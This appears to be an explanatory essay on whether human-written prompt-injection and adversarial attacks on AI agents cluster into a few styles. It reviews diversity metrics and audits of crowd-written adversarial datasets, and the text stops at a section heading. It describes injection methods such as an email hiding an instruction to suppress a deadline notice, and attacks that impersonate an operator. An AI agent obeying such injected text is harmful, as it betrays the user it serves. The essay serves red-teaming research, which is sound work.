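# Do human-written attacks on AI agents cluster around a few styles?

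## What it means for attacks to cluster, and how clustering is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as email, a browser or a code editor, to act on a user's behalf. For example, an agent asked to summarize the morning's mail opens the mailbox, reads the messages, files a few of them and writes the summary. An agent can also send money or delete files, so its mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer. Companies therefore pay or invite people to attack their agents before criminals do. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A bookshop, for instance, might invite fifty customers to spend an afternoon trying to get its shopping assistant to give a discount that the shop's rules forbid.

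Prompt injection, the attack that most concerns builders of agents, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. For example, a customer might tell a bookshop's AI assistant that he manages the shop and has just lifted the limit on discounts. An indirect injection is placed in material that the agent reads while working for somebody else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize urgent emails. One email, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark another email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent obeys, the user may miss the deadline.

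Language model researchers use a related practice called adversarial data collection, in which people write examples that a model gets wrong and other people get right. A writer might take the sentence "The museum opens every day except Monday" and ask how many days a week people can visit. If the model answers seven and other readers answer six, the example goes into the dataset. Often the writer sees the model's answer immediately and rewrites the question until the model fails. Researchers call this setup having a "model in the loop".

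Red teaming and adversarial data collection both depend on what people think of trying, and people may keep thinking of the same things. Suppose red teamers make 2,000 attempts on an agent and 1,000 of them work, giving an attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attempts) of 50%. If all 1,000 successful attacks pose as a message from the system's operator, the developer has 1,000 examples of the same weakness. Training the agent to distrust such messages might bring the success rate close to zero, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the agent also obeys an instruction inside a story or a forged error report.

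*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches automatically for prompt-injection weaknesses. It reports the diversity and coverage of the program's findings alongside its success rate, since a high rate may come from exploiting one weakness repeatedly. It classifies each test by the intended harm, the method of injection, and the location of the injected text, such as a mailbox or a calendar. A thousand attacks can cover many harms and locations but all use the same method. That method is the attack style, meaning the general approach, such as posing as a system message, regardless of wording. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates the kind of harm from the style, because one style can serve many harms and vice versa.

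### Styles, people and wording

Attacks can cluster by style, author or wording, and a set can cluster in any one of these ways without the other two. Three invented collections of 1,000 attacks illustrate the difference.

Attacks can cluster by style, author or wording, and one kind of clustering can occur without the others. If five hundred people write two attacks each in their own words, but every attack poses as a system message, the attacks cluster only by style. If one participant writes 900 of 1,000 attacks but uses fifteen styles and seldom repeats a phrase, they cluster only by author. If three hundred people copy twelve templates from a chat channel with small changes, and each template uses a different method, the attacks form twelve groups of near-identical texts, but they span twelve styles and no author dominates.

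Each kind of clustering also has a different remedy. If attacks fall into a few styles, an organiser can offer prizes for neglected ones. If a few people write most of the attacks, the organiser should recruit more participants, and if many attacks repeat the same wording, the organiser should remove duplicates before counting successes. Real data can show one kind of clustering without another as clearly as the invented cases do. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the 50 most active of 464 participants produced about 88% of the activity, but the attempts spread over 27 labelled strategies.

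Clustering by author is easy to measure. The analyst ranks participants by the number of attacks they sent and adds up their shares of the total, starting with the most active. Clustering by style or wording takes more work to measure because someone must first decide which attacks belong together.

### Sorting attacks into groups

The most direct way to count styles is to list them and have people or a model assign each attack to one. Wang and colleagues use a list of eleven, including role play, slang, misspellings, false authority, appeals to emotion, hypothetical framing and undisguised requests. A language model reads each attack and gives it the one label that fits.

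Real attacks mix methods. A single message can pose as the system's operator, claim an emergency and demand silence. Dziemian and colleagues therefore let an attack carry several labels, and the average attempt received about four. Using one label per attack is more convenient because the styles' shares then add up to one. With several labels, a style's share is a share of labels, not of attacks, and a style counts as much when it merely accompanies others as when it is the only one used.

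Their list also shows how much judgement goes into a set of labels. A model first described up to eight strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups, a model named each group from a sample of ten descriptions, and another model cut the names down to a short list. The researchers inspected that list by hand and settled on 27 labels, though they could have divided the same attacks into 15 or 60.

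Labellers make mistakes as well. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies statistics from ecology to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. He warns that this approach shares ecology's problem of identifying species correctly. In one study he cites, experts who were asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time. Attack styles are less clearly separated than bumblebee species. If a study does not report how often its labellers agree, readers cannot tell a rare style from a labelling error.

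Instead of using a list, researchers can have a computer compare the texts. Exact copies are easy to find, but an exact match misses copies that differ by even one character. To find looser resemblances, researchers turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. They usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

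One of two common ways to form groups from these similarities is to link every pair of texts whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold and treat any set of texts joined by a chain of links as a cluster. For example, if attacks A and B have a similarity of 0.85, B and C also 0.85, and A and C only 0.60, a threshold of 0.8 puts all three in one cluster, because B connects A and C even though they are not much alike. A threshold of 0.9 leaves no links, so each attack is its own cluster. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) linked contest attacks above 0.9, while Dziemian and colleagues used the same embedding model a year later with a threshold of 0.8. Because the thresholds differ, the two studies' cluster counts are not comparable.

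With the other method, k-means, the analyst fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance. The program places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns k groups whether or not the texts form natural groups, so the number of clusters cannot be a finding.

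Attacks that are close together in an embedding don't necessarily use the same method. Two attacks on a calendar assistant may be close because both mention meetings, even if one tells a story and the other forges an error report. Zou and colleagues reduced this risk by linking only attacks with different targets, so that a shared target could not explain the resemblance. To build their list of strategies, Dziemian and colleagues embedded descriptions of the methods instead of the attacks. Wang and colleagues object to the whole approach because attacks can be far apart in an embedding without being different kinds of attack, and because a distance threshold is hard to choose. This is a good objection to using embeddings to identify styles, but it has little force for near-identical wording, since high similarity does detect shared templates.

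### From groups to a single number

A simple count of styles gives a style with one attack the same weight as a style with five hundred. Ecologists had the same problem when counting species and solved it with an effective number, which gives rare species less weight. The formula is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of attacks in each style. This means multiplying each share by its natural logarithm, adding the results, reversing the sign, and raising e (about 2.718) to that power.

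Suppose five styles have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The style with 0.4 contributes 0.367 to the sum, the style with 0.3 contributes 0.361, and the three small ones contribute 0.230 each. The total is about 1.42, and e to the power 1.42 is about 4.1, which is the effective number of styles. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) describes a system with an effective number of h as being as diverse as one made of h equally common species. If each style had a fifth of the attacks, the effective number would be exactly 5. With one style at 96% and four at 1% each, it would be about 1.25, which fits the intuition that such a set hardly varies.

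The sum before the last step, 1.42, is the Shannon entropy. Böhme also divides it by the largest value it could take, here ln 5, or 1.61, to get an evenness of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Evenness measures only how equally the attacks are spread across the styles. Two equally common styles score 1, and so do fifty, so a high evenness doesn't mean there are many styles.

Other formulas for the effective number can give quite different results. A common one divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives more weight to the common styles and yields 3.6 for the same example. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of 73 websites that people built with an AI coding tool, reports an effective number of designs of 8.0 by the entropy formula and 6.0 by the sum-of-squares formula. A third calculation, which uses the similarities between the sites without sorting them into groups, gives 12.0.

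The third calculation belongs to a family of scores that *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced to machine learning. The analyst fills a square table with the similarity of every text to every other, divides each entry by the number of texts, computes the table's eigenvalues (numbers that show how its content divides into independent directions), and uses these in place of the shares in the entropy formula. The score ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical, to the number of texts, when no two have anything in common. If the texts fall into five groups with the shares from the example above, and are identical within each group and wholly unlike those in other groups, the eigenvalues are those shares and the score is again 4.1. The analyst doesn't need a list of labels or a threshold, but the score still depends on which features the similarities measure. In the website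 study, it rose from 12.0 to 16.3 when the researchers compared only the top part of each page.

The most common embedding measure is mean pairwise cosine distance, the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. A value near 0 means that the texts are almost the same, and higher values mean more spread. The measure is a poor guide to the number of styles. Suppose that texts of the same style are identical, texts of different styles are at distance 1, and all styles are equally common. In a large collection, two styles then give a mean distance of 0.50, five give 0.80, ten give 0.90 and twenty give 0.95, so doubling the number of styles from ten to twenty raises the mean by only 0.05. Ten styles at a distance of about 0.56 from one another also give 0.50, so the mean cannot distinguish ten related styles from two unrelated ones.

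Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested for this kind of failure. Following older work outside computing, they split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). They built collections of 10,000 items, some from simulated points and some from Wikipedia text on known topics, changed one component at a time, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three components, and Graph Entropy, which first turns the texts into a network, did best overall. The ranking may not hold for red teaming, since Wikipedia topics are not attack methods, but the three components still apply. A claim that attacks are "diverse" could mean that there are many styles,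 that no style dominates, or that the styles have little in common, and reporting one average distance doesn't make clear which is meant.

### Estimating the styles that nobody has tried

The measures so far describe only the attacks already collected, but developers care at least as much about attacks they haven't seen yet. During their wartime code-breaking, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to use the rare items in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be of a new kind. They divided the number of kinds seen exactly once by the size of the sample. If 200 attacks contain six styles that occur only once, the estimated chance that the next attack will use a new style is 6 divided by 200, or 3%.

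The 3% is the chance that the next attack uses a new style, not the number of styles still missing. A single unseen style could account for it, as could a hundred very rare ones. Estimating the number of unseen styles takes stronger assumptions. A standard formula, Chao's, squares the number of styles seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. With six styles seen once and three seen twice, it estimates 36 divided by 6, or six unseen styles. Böhme advises treating the resulting totals as lower bounds, since there may be many rare species in regions where nobody has looked. The number unseen can be very large. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's works as a sample of his vocabulary and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that he never used.

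The Good-Turing estimate assumes that attacks are independent draws from one population in which the chance of each style stays fixed. Red teaming fits this assumption poorly because attackers talk to each other, read the same guides and copy what works. Suppose that, after the first 200 attacks, participants notice four of the six one-off styles and copy each of them ten times. The collection now holds 240 attacks and only two styles seen once, so the estimate drops from 3% to 0.8% even though nobody has tried a new style. The lower figure makes the search look nearly complete, but a newcomer who has read none of the earlier attacks is as likely as before to bring an unseen style.

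Sorting can push the estimate the other way. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that when an analyst leaves paraphrases in separate groups, the number of kinds seen once rises, and so does the estimate of what is missing. Prolific authors are another problem, because two hundred attacks by one person reflect that person's habits and are little evidence of what anyone else would write. A partial fix is to treat each participant, rather than each attack, as one sample that contributes a set of styles. Böhme describes a statistical model of this form for test inputs that belong to several species at once. This would keep a prolific author from dominating the count, but it would not correct for copying between authors.

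Böhme's experiments give some idea of how far the estimates go wrong when the probabilities don't stay fixed. He studied fuzzers, programs that bombard software with generated inputs to find faults. The one he tested learns from its successes, so its probabilities shift as it runs. Over six programs and a combined 8.2 months of running time, the estimates still became more accurate as the inputs accumulated. In one run, however, a forecast made after ten minutes predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of program statements by minute fifteen. It reached 83.3%, because it had found a productive type of input and generated more like it. Böhme expects such shifts to fade as discoveries slow down. That is plausible for a machine working alone on one program, but there is much less reason to expect it in a contest where a participant can post a new template on the last day.

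Even with independent draws, the estimate would cover only the attacks that these attackers might write. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, whose estimates hold only for the inputs they can generate. If no participant knows a certain language or file format, the sample cannot include attacks that depend on it, and the estimate for unseen styles could be 0% no matter how many such styles exist.

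### Few compared with what

The list of labels affects the number of clusters, just as the threshold did for attacks A, B and C. Consider six attacks: a false notice from the system's operator, a false message from the user's manager, a false message from the user, a bedtime story, a game, and a request in a rare dialect. An analyst whose labels are impersonation, fiction and unusual language would sort them into three groups, while one with a separate label for each attack would have six.

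| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Styles found | 3 | 6 |
| Effective number of styles | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Estimated chance that the next attack is of a new style | 17% | 100% |

Half of the attacks share one style on the short list, so the collection looks concentrated, while on the long list no two attacks share a style and the search has hardly begun. Both analysts are correct, because the definition of a style depends on the analyst's aim, as Böhme argues for the definition of a species in software testing. A developer who plans to verify the sender of every message can treat all impersonation as one style, because one defence would stop it. A developer who trains a model to ignore forged system notices needs the finer list, because the false message from the manager might still work.

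The claim that attackers used only a few styles therefore means little unless one knows what a larger number would have looked like under the same list, threshold and amount of data. If twenty styles are equally likely, the formula for random draws in *The Statistical Compass* implies that 20 attacks will show about 13 of them on average and that 200 attacks will show practically all. A small study will therefore find fewer styles than a large contest even when the attackers are equally inventive. The count also depends on whether the analyst sorts all attempts or only the successful ones, because successful attacks reflect the target's weaknesses as well as the writers' habits. If a target had only one flaw, the successful attacks would all share one style, however varied the attackers were.

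Comparing attacks with other writing can give "few" a meaning, and each comparison answers a different question. Comparing attacks with ordinary writing by similar people tests whether trying to fool a model narrows what they write. People also reuse forms in everyday letters and exam questions, so an effective number of 4 for attacks would be unremarkable if the same people's harmless messages also came to 4. Comparing human attacks with machine attacks, using equal numbers of attempts on the same target, tests whether another source would have found more styles.

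For security, the most important comparison is between the attacks people wrote and all the attacks that would work, because the working attacks that people didn't write remain untested. No one has a complete list of working attacks. Automated searches such as the one by He and colleagues can fill in part of it by trying combinations of harm, method and place, but any style that neither people nor machines have tried will still be missing.

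## What audits of crowd-written language datasets found

Paid writers repeat themselves even when they aren't asked to fool a model. Much of the evidence comes from datasets for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and labels a hypothesis as true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the premise "A woman is reading on a train", the hypothesis "A person is reading" is an entailment, "The woman is asleep" is a contradiction, and "The woman is on her way to work" is neutral.

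Researchers built the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) by showing photo captions to crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. SNLI has about 550,000 examples. MultiNLI, a successor of similar size, took its premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

### The hypothesis-only test

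Nobody should be able to label a hypothesis reliably without seeing the premise. In the hypothesis-only test of this, researchers train a model on only the hypotheses and their labels, then compare its accuracy on new examples with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. If the model beats the baseline, a little of the difference may come from general knowledge, since some hypotheses are implausible whatever the premise, but the rest comes from the way people wrote the hypotheses.

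Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran the test with a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a sentence. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, while always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same kind of guessing.

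The classifier did well because the writers had habits. To contradict a caption, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never", or said the people in the photo were asleep. To write an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog") or deleted words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer, because writers added a reason or a purpose. Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts, traces of how a dataset was written that let a model find the answer without doing the task. (Model-written datasets contain them too.) More capable systems relied on the same patterns. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three, and the best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong.

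Some of the habits probably came from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave one worked example, about two dogs running through a field. The model answer for entailment described animals outdoors, and the one for neutral described puppies running to catch a stick. In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment, and purpose clauses are a sign of neutral. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the writers. Showing participants a sample attack in a red-teaming contest could prime them in the same way.

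The hypothesis-only test measures how well the wording predicts the label, so a high score does not mean that the writers used only a few shortcuts. Twenty shortcuts, each tied to one label, could help a classifier as much as two. Even the words most indicative of a label appear in at most 8% of the sentences with that label, and Gururangan and colleagues infer that the writers used many different shortcuts.

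It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to human writers. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on ten datasets with a neural network instead of word counts, and beat the majority baseline on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MultiNLI (about 55% against 35%), the only two datasets in which people wrote the hypotheses themselves. But the model also scored 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4% on a dataset whose hypotheses a program had built from templates. That is 61% of the possible improvement over the baseline, compared with 53% on SNLI. By this measure, labels were at least as predictable from the templated hypotheses as from the human-written ones.

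### Habits of individual writers

An artifact can come from the whole crowd or from a few prolific writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, distinguished between these possibilities in three datasets for which they knew who wrote each example. They used MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on elementary science and CommonsenseQA on everyday knowledge.

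| | MultiNLI | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 11,096 | 5,457 |
| Writers | 380 | 132 | 84 |
| Share written by the five busiest | 22% | 70% | 53% |
| Change in accuracy on unseen writers, in points | −4.6 to +2.5 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 |

They first trained a model to recognise the five busiest writers in each dataset from their text. They scored it by F1, which combines how often the model's guesses are right with how many of a writer's examples it finds. A perfect score is 1. In CommonsenseQA the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. In OpenBookQA the model scored 0.8 for the busiest writer, who had produced 24% of the questions. In MultiNLI every score was below 0.5.

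Next, Geva and colleagues formed five groups of five less active writers in each dataset. They left one group at a time out of training and compared the model's accuracy on that group's examples with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size. The bottom row of the table gives the range of differences over the five groups. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by up to 23 points. That largest gap is based on only about 44 questions and varied by several points between repeated runs, so its exact size is unreliable, but a drop in all five groups is hard to dismiss as noise. In CommonsenseQA, accuracy was higher for some groups and lower for others, and the results were just as noisy. In MultiNLI, the difference was less than 5 points for every group.

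Geva and colleagues tested whether unseen writers had simply written harder questions. They held out each of the five most prolific writers in turn, then moved between 10% and 30% of that writer's examples into the training data. If the questions were just harder, a few examples should have made little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which means the model had not learned the writer's habits before. In MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed.

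Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI escaped the problem because it is much larger and its writers contributed more evenly. No writer dominates it, and a model can hardly tell its writers apart. Yet in the hypothesis-only test, a model can guess more than half of its labels. MultiNLI's writers share the habits that make this possible, so adding more writers of the same kind, with the same instructions, would probably not remove them. Broader recruitment can fix the problem in OpenBookQA, where the habits were specific to individual writers.

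### Adversarial NLI and its three rounds

Unlike these writers, those in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) were trying to fool a model. Each writer received a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer then saw the probability the model had assigned to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. Writers earned a bonus for each one that passed.

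In round 1, Nie and colleagues used BERT, a language model they had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For round 2 they switched to the stronger RoBERTa and added the round-1 examples to its training data. They also trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. For round 3 they added the round-2 examples and drew on news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia, the only source in the first two rounds. Checkers confirmed that writers had fooled the model in 18% of attempts in round 1, 8% in round 2 and 9% in round 3.

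This procedure removed the old artifacts. When Nie and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, as expected no better than the 33% from guessing. The model in the loop had learned the giveaways in those datasets, so a hypothesis that contained one was unlikely to cause an error. But when the training data included Adversarial NLI's own hypotheses, the scores rose to 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, well above chance. The writers had left new giveaways, though weaker ones than in SNLI, where the same model scored 71.4%.

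A model that also read the passages scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, so in the last two rounds reading the passage added less than three points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the examples were too hard for the models of the day. They rule out bad training data by showing that a model trained only on this data reaches about 86% on MultiNLI. Their conclusion seems right, but the examples still contain giveaways, which they attribute to habits of phrasing such as using more negation in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues had found the same habit in SNLI.

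Writers' individual habits mattered less. Part of the test set came from writers whose work never entered the training data, and Nie and colleagues call the difference in accuracy on this part negligible. For models trained on all three rounds, the difference is 3 to 5 points. That is small compared with OpenBookQA's, but it is probably real because it appears only after training. Before training on any of the rounds, BERT scored 19.8% on the whole test set and 19.9% on the unseen writers' part. After training on all three, it scored 50.5% and 46.3%.

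### Did the writers' favourites change?

Nie and colleagues had a linguist label 500 successful examples from each round, marking every type of reasoning each example required. Numerical reasoning, such as working out someone's age from two dates, occurred in 38% of the round 1 examples and 32% of the round 2 examples. The round 3 figure is 10% in their table but 17% in their text. The table's average over the three rounds is 27%, which is consistent only with the 10% figure.

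Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, suggest that writers try many things and then converge on whatever the current model gets wrong. The round-1 model was weak on numbers, so many of the round-1 examples used them. The next model was trained on those examples, so numbers worked less well and the writers moved on to other approaches.

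They also relabelled the examples more thoroughly. One linguist spent several hundred hours assigning 40 kinds of label to all 3,200 examples in the three development sets, the portions set aside for checking models during research. The results agree with the earlier ones only in part:

| Kind of reasoning | Labelling | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Nie and colleagues | 38% | 32% | 10% |
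| | Williams and colleagues | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| Wordplay, word order and implied meaning | Nie and colleagues | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| | Williams and colleagues | 30% | 29% | 26% |
| Outside knowledge and plausibility | Nie and colleagues | 53% | 59% | 63% |
| | Williams and colleagues | 58% | 63% | 64% |

With the finer labels, the use of numbers falls by half rather than three quarters, and tricky language becomes slightly less common in round 3 rather than more common.

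A second linguist labelled 200 of the examples, which shows how reliable each row is. Williams and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The labellers agreed well only on numbers, where kappa was 0.68. It was 0.45 for basic inferences such as negation and synonyms, 0.27 for references and names, 0.25 for tricky language and 0.16 for outside knowledge. A change of a few points in tricky language is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The paper also reports average raw agreement of 92% for the broad categories and 75% for the fine ones, but its appendix has the broad categories between 61% and 86%, so the two averages are probably swapped.

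The fall in numbers may also have come from a change in the passages in round 3. Nie and colleagues found numbers in 72% and 73% of the passages in the first two rounds but in only 42% of those in round 3. Wikipedia articles are full of dates, while a short story gives a writer less to calculate. Williams and colleagues found numerical reasoning in 39.7% of the examples based on Wikipedia and in 3.5% of those based on fiction.

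These figures allow the three rounds to be compared on Wikipedia passages alone. The development sets contain 1,000 Wikipedia examples from each of the first two rounds and 200 from the third. If 39.7% of all 2,200 involve numbers, that makes about 873. Rounds 1 and 2 account for 408 and 385 of them, which leaves about 80 for round 3. The share of numerical examples on Wikipedia passages therefore stayed close to 40%, at about 41%, 39% and 40% in the three rounds. The change of sources explains the overall drop, which had been the best-known sign that writers in Adversarial NLI abandoned a favourite approach.

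There is stronger evidence for a rise in basic inferences, from 31% of examples in round 1 to 41% in round 2, when both rounds used Wikipedia. By the same calculation, they make up about 42% of the Wikipedia part of round 3. Word counts also show a rise in negation, which appears in 6% of round-1 hypotheses and 10% of those in round 2. So when the model changed from BERT to a retrained RoBERTa, the writers' successful examples shifted somewhat towards negation and word meaning, while examples involving numbers remained as common as before.

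### The same passages against three models

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) is better suited to the question because its passages stayed the same. They came from SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. A writer composed a question and highlighted the answer, and won if the model's answer shared too few words with it. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of three increasingly strong models, BiDAF (an older reading system), BERT and RoBERTa. The writers won 59% of their attempts against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa.

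Bartolo and colleagues then labelled 100 questions from each set by what a reader must do to answer them. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of ordinary SQuAD questions, but for 8% of the questions that BiDAF got wrong. Paraphrase, outside knowledge and multi-step reasoning became more common, and the last two kept increasing as the model got stronger.

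Comparison questions, such as which of two people took office first, moved the other way. They made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF (eleven questions), 1% of those against BERT (one) and 3% of those against RoBERTa (three). Such small counts would be weak evidence alone, but BiDAF really was bad at comparisons. On a separate dataset where they make up about 60% of the questions, it scored 8.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer, while BERT scored 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. That is less than a third of either model's score, whereas on ordinary questions BiDAF reached about two thirds of their scores (54.3 against 82.7 and 82.8). Writers apparently found this weakness in BiDAF and stopped using comparison questions when they no longer worked.

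The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage also fell, from an average of 3.0 in SQuAD to 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 in the three new sets. Most of the drop came with the first model, but the model may not have caused it, because writers also saw an on-screen instruction to avoid using words from the passage. The further drop from 2.2 to 2.0 is easier to attribute to the models, since the instruction stayed the same.

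Bartolo and colleagues conclude that questions became more diverse when a model was in the loop, and more so with stronger models. They base this on the questions' opening words, a wider spread of question lengths, and the variety of reasoning in the labelled samples. They do not compute a single measure such as an effective number of styles, so the size of the increase is unknown. An increase is plausible because more than half of the ordinary questions were of one easy type, and writers had to think of something else when the model could already answer that type.

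The shift between models was also limited, since most of what RoBERTa could learn from questions written against it was already present in questions written against the much weaker BiDAF. On the questions written to beat it, RoBERTa scored 22.1 after training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, 39.9 after training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself.

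### Following the model's weaknesses

Both projects support the claim that people's successful examples reflect what the current model gets wrong. *Beat the AI* adds that some favourite styles change when the model does. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested many models on both datasets, with compatible results. The examples generally lowered scores, but tended to do so more for the model people had written them against than for the others.

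Part of that result follows from the rules, because a dataset that keeps only the questions one model failed is bound to be hard for that model. Bartolo and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty depends on the particular copy by retraining each model on the same data with a different random starting point. The original BERT had answered none of the retained questions exactly right, while retrained copies answered about 20% of them. Retrained copies of BiDAF answered about 11%, and those of RoBERTa about 16%. Most of the questions therefore exploited weaknesses shared by copies of the same model.

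The audits do not show that people trying to fool a model always converge on a few methods. Writers in *Beat the AI* produced more varied questions than ordinary question writers did. In Adversarial NLI, reasoning about numbers stayed common through three rounds on Wikipedia text, but it never reached half of the examples and usually appeared alongside other kinds of reasoning. This matters for red teaming because repeating an exercise would add little if attackers always converged on the same few methods. If they instead follow the current model's weaknesses, each new version of an agent will draw somewhat different attacks, and repeating the exercise will uncover new problems.

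### The missing control group

None of the audited datasets came with a control group of similar people who wrote about the same passages without trying to fool a model, so the audits cannot show whether trying to fool one narrowed or widened what people wrote. SQuAD is the closest thing to a control group for *Beat the AI*, but its writers had different instructions and did not have to pass the same screening. Adversarial NLI differs from SNLI in the length and source of its passages, its bonuses and the feedback writers received, and any of these differences could have changed the mix of examples.

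Comparisons within *Beat the AI* are easier to interpret because the study was designed to vary only the model. But every writer qualified by practising against BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, and may have carried habits from that practice over to the other two.

The development sets of Adversarial NLI also contain only examples that fooled the model, and in the later rounds fewer than one in ten attempts did. Roughly 40% of the successful Wikipedia examples involve numbers, but because of this selection, that share may reflect the models' weaknesses more than the writers' habits. Separating the two requires recording failed attempts or randomly assigning writers to conditions. Later experiments used random assignment, one of them over 20 rounds.

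## Controlled experiments on writing examples to fool a model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, supplied the missing control group. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (a slightly more accurate model), or questions with no model to fool. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. For each passage they were given, workers wrote five questions and highlighted the answers in the text.

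Every writer earned $0.75 for five questions, which took two to three minutes. Writers with a model to fool earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all the work of any writer who failed 20% or more of these checks. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced roughly 50,000 questions per group. Because the researchers assigned writers to groups at random, consistent differences between the groups must come from having a model to fool, including the bonus and live feedback.

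### Trying to fool a model and keeping only the successes

Kaushik and colleagues also built three sets of questions for each model to separate the effect of trying to fool it from the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it.

If a writer fooled BERT with two of the five questions about a passage, the researchers put those two in a successful set. For a random set, they drew two of the same five at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT. For an ordinary set, they drew two questions about that passage from the group with no model. Comparing the ordinary and random sets shows the effect of trying to fool BERT. Comparing the random and successful sets, which have the same passages and writers, shows the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it. The second comparison understates that effect because many questions in the random set also fooled BERT (about half or more,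 judging by the numbers of passages and questions).

The question types show both effects. For BERT, the percentages were:

| | Ordinary set | Random set | Successful set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with "what" | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| Begins with "who" | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| Begins with "when" | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Needs numerical reasoning | 7% | 18% | 11% |

The first three rows cover 1,130 questions per set. Trying to fool BERT cut the share of "when" questions by about a third, and selection then halved the remaining share. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and names, and that writers noticed this and asked about other things.

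The last row is based on only 100 questions per set. The rise from 7 to 18 numerical questions is probably real, and Kaushik and colleagues think writers had found a weakness in BERT. But if numerical questions fooled BERT especially often, the successful set should contain more of them than the random set. It contains seven fewer, though that gap could be chance. The ELECTRA groups showed no rise, with 10 numerical questions in the ordinary set, 9 in the random set and 8 in the successful set.

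Trying to fool the model also made the questions only slightly harder. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 32.5% of the ordinary set and 29.6% of the random set. For ELECTRA, the figures were 44.8% and 40.2% on its own two sets. If anything, these figures exaggerate the difference, because the researchers used only passages on which someone had already fooled the model.

### Training on the questions

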